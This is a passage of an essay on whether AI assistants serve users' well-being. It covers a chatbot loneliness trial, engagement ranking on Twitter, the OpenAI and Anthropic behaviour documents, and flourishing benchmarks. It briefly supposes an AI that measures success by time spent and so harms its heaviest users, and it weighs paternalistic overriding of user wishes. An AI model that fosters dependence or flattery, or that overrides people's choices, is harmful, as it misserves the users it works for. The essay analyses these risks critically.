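The evidence so far is discouraging. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes two studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. One was a randomised trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. The researchers assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

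The assigned conditions had small and mixed effects. People who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who had open-ended ones, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. Voice seemed to help at first compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. The clearest pattern, which held in every condition, was that people who spent longer with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

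The researchers assigned voices and topics at random, but participants chose how long to chat beyond a small daily minimum. So the trial doesn't show that heavy use causes loneliness. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, and they might have been even lonelier without one. The trial couldn't test this because it had no group without a chatbot.

Either explanation is a problem for an AI that measures success by time spent. If chatting makes people lonely, the AI would harm the users with whom it scored highest. If people chat because they are lonely, it would count their loneliness as a sign of success. Some emotionally dependent users may also have wanted the conversations more than they enjoyed them, as some addicts do with drugs.

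OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company has since worked with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress, respond with care and point people to real-world support. OpenAI says an update on 3 October 2025 led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. That figure measures what the model wrote, not whether it helped people in distress, who could have told the company if it did.

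### Clicks and stated wishes on Twitter

Thumbs ratings and time spent are both rough evidence of preferences, and neither shows whether better evidence would lead to a different conclusion. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues studied whether Twitter users would say they wanted the posts that the platform's algorithm picked for them. The algorithm ranked posts largely by how likely users were to click, reply or share, so it relied on revealed preferences.

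In February 2023, researchers recruited about 800 Twitter users and collected two sets of posts for each. The first came from the top of the user's normal feed, and the second contained the latest posts from accounts the user followed. The users then said how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38%. Readers said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they didn't prefer them to the political posts in the chronological feed. Across all topics, however, they liked the algorithm's selection slightly better, so clicks were a poor guide to readers' preferences mainly for political posts.

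Ellis and Huang had found that past choices and written instructions predicted people's gambles about equally well. The results probably differ because choosing between two lotteries takes some thought, while people can click on an infuriating post before deciding whether they want to read it. The better source of preferences therefore depends on the kind of decision.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may have strengthened echo chambers, because users were less keen on posts from the other side. Someone who values being well informed might, on reflection, want some of those posts back. The researchers calculated this ranking from survey answers and did not have people use it for a month, so the study can't show whether it would have made them happier.

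### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers now also publish documents that describe how their assistants should treat users, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The foundation of the new version is faithfulness to human intent, and its other four values are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected,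 following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work.

Neither user well-being nor pleasure is one of the five. A user's misery can still matter under harm minimisation or care, but mostly as something the model should notice while helping the user do what they want. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from a year earlier, more specifically asked the assistant to support people's ties to the rest of the world and to avoid language that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

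Anthropic treats a user's well-being as a separate consideration from what the user asks for. *Claude's Constitution* is the company's final authority on how its model Claude should behave, and it is used directly in training. The January 2026 version (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists what Claude should attend to when it helps someone. The list includes the person's request, the aim behind it, the unstated standards a good answer should meet, the person's right to make their own decisions, and the person's well-being. Attending to well-being means giving weight to long-term flourishing as well as immediate interests.

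Anthropic's idea of well-being is wider than pleasure. Askell and colleagues want Claude to encourage real connection with other people and to support a person's growth, both of which would appear on an objective list. They also want people to return to Claude only because it does them good, as they would return to a friend who cares about them. They treat reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply supply it. In that case, what counts as good for the user depends on an idealised preference, so Anthropic's idea of well-being isn't fully independent of preferences either.

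Both documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. OpenAI says its current models may not always match the new Spec either, and is looking for training methods that would help, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). Because the documents are prose, they assign no numerical weights to a user's wishes and well-being. When the two conflict, the model has to judge how much each matters, and it may judge differently from one conversation to the next.

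### Who decides what is good for a user

A company that tells its model to look after people's well-being can be accused of replacing their idea of a good life with its own, a complaint that Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy expresses. The complaint is stronger when one company's model advises hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI seems to share this concern, since it writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it doesn't want control of AI to be concentrated in the hands of a few.

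OpenAI wants its model to help people think and then leave the decision to them. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that aims at immediate approval is of little use in situations the user didn't foresee, but privately deciding what somebody "really" wants undermines that person's agency, "risking paternalism or worse". So the model should consider how the user might respond to information, overlooked consequences, or a chance to think. If a user is about to send an angry email, it can point out that they may regret it. But it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

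Harsanyi let idealised preferences override manifest ones, whereas OpenAI treats them only as a reason for the model to speak up. If the depressed woman asked for help telling her sister to stay away, the model could mention that she had sounded more cheerful after the sisters' last walk and ask whether she was sure. If she was, it should write the message. Mowshowitz bluntly describes the policy as warning people that they are being idiots and then letting them be idiots.

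Askell and colleagues reach a similar position by first giving well-being weight of its own and then limiting how Claude may act on it. They regard moralising and paternalism as disrespectful, and when someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, they think Claude should generally favour the person's autonomy. To judge what is good for people, Claude can draw on what humanity has learned about being a good presence in someone's life, such as that flattery and isolation do harm. This avoids relying on one company's theory of the good life, but it works less well where traditions disagree, for instance about whether isolation harms a nun who has chosen it.

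Mowshowitz thinks many of OpenAI's new examples are too easy, because the considerations in each all favour the same answer and a model can't learn from them what to do when considerations conflict. The angry email seems to be one of these, since most people who cool down are glad they didn't send it, and their later preferences, mood and relationships all favour waiting. The depressed woman's refusal of treatment is hard because she may never change her mind. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI cut back passages telling the model to love humanity, which the company had classed as guidance on style. A model that cared about the depressed woman might keep gently raising treatment after a model that only supported her decisions had stopped.

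In practice the two companies' assistants would probably treat her much alike. Both could encourage her, and neither should deceive her or act without her knowledge. They come closest to counting severe suffering separately in how they handle a crisis. OpenAI's model is supposed to recognise distress and guide people towards help, whatever they came to talk about. But this rule governs what the model says and applies to danger as well as pain, so even in a crisis the model is not trading a person's preferences against their feelings.

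### Scoring models on flourishing

Some researchers have started to test whether assistants are good for people. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on 1,229 questions and scored their answers on seven dimensions, including close relationships, health, character, meaning, and faith. Happiness and life satisfaction together counted as one dimension. The best models scored 72 out of 100, and none met the researchers' standard on every dimension.

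The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven scores, which is the seventh root of their product. A model that scores 90 on six dimensions and 10 on the seventh gets about 66, although its ordinary average is 79. The designers chose to penalize a low score on any dimension more than an ordinary average would, as Armstrong's smooth minimum does. They also gave faith the same weight as happiness, which many users would not.

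*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, is a larger and newer test that covers whole conversations. It combines 809 measures from 26 benchmarks. Each measure describes something a model might do that is good or bad for a user's mind, body or social life. Ten models held 48,540 conversations with simulated users, six for each model on each measure, and a language model judged the transcripts.

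The models did the desirable thing in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable thing in only 53.1%. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 percentage points for avoiding harm and 15.9 for being helpful. Emotional support was a common strength. The weakest area by far was learning, where models showed the desirable behaviour 45.9% of the time and avoided the undesirable one 16.3% of the time.

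The low score for learning may partly reflect models doing what users ask. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count it as beneficial to guide a student towards working out a solution rather than complete the task for them. But a student who asks for a finished essay wants the task completed. Anthropic's test would be whether the student would endorse that help on reflection, and the answer would differ between someone studying for a career and someone getting through a compulsory course. A fixed measure can't distinguish between these students, so a model could lower its score by writing the essay for the student in the compulsory course, even if that serves them well.

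The users were simulated, so these results don't show how anyone felt. The measures rest on research or expert opinion about which behaviours tend to help. A majority of human experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, while guessing would have produced agreement in about half. This shows that the judge usually recognises the behaviour. Finding out whether the behaviour improves people's lives would take trials with real users that last longer than a month and include some participants who use no chatbot.

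The rankings also changed with the age of the simulated user and the weight given to each measure. A parent who cares most about a child's learning and an adult who wants comfort after a divorce could reasonably choose different models from the same ten.
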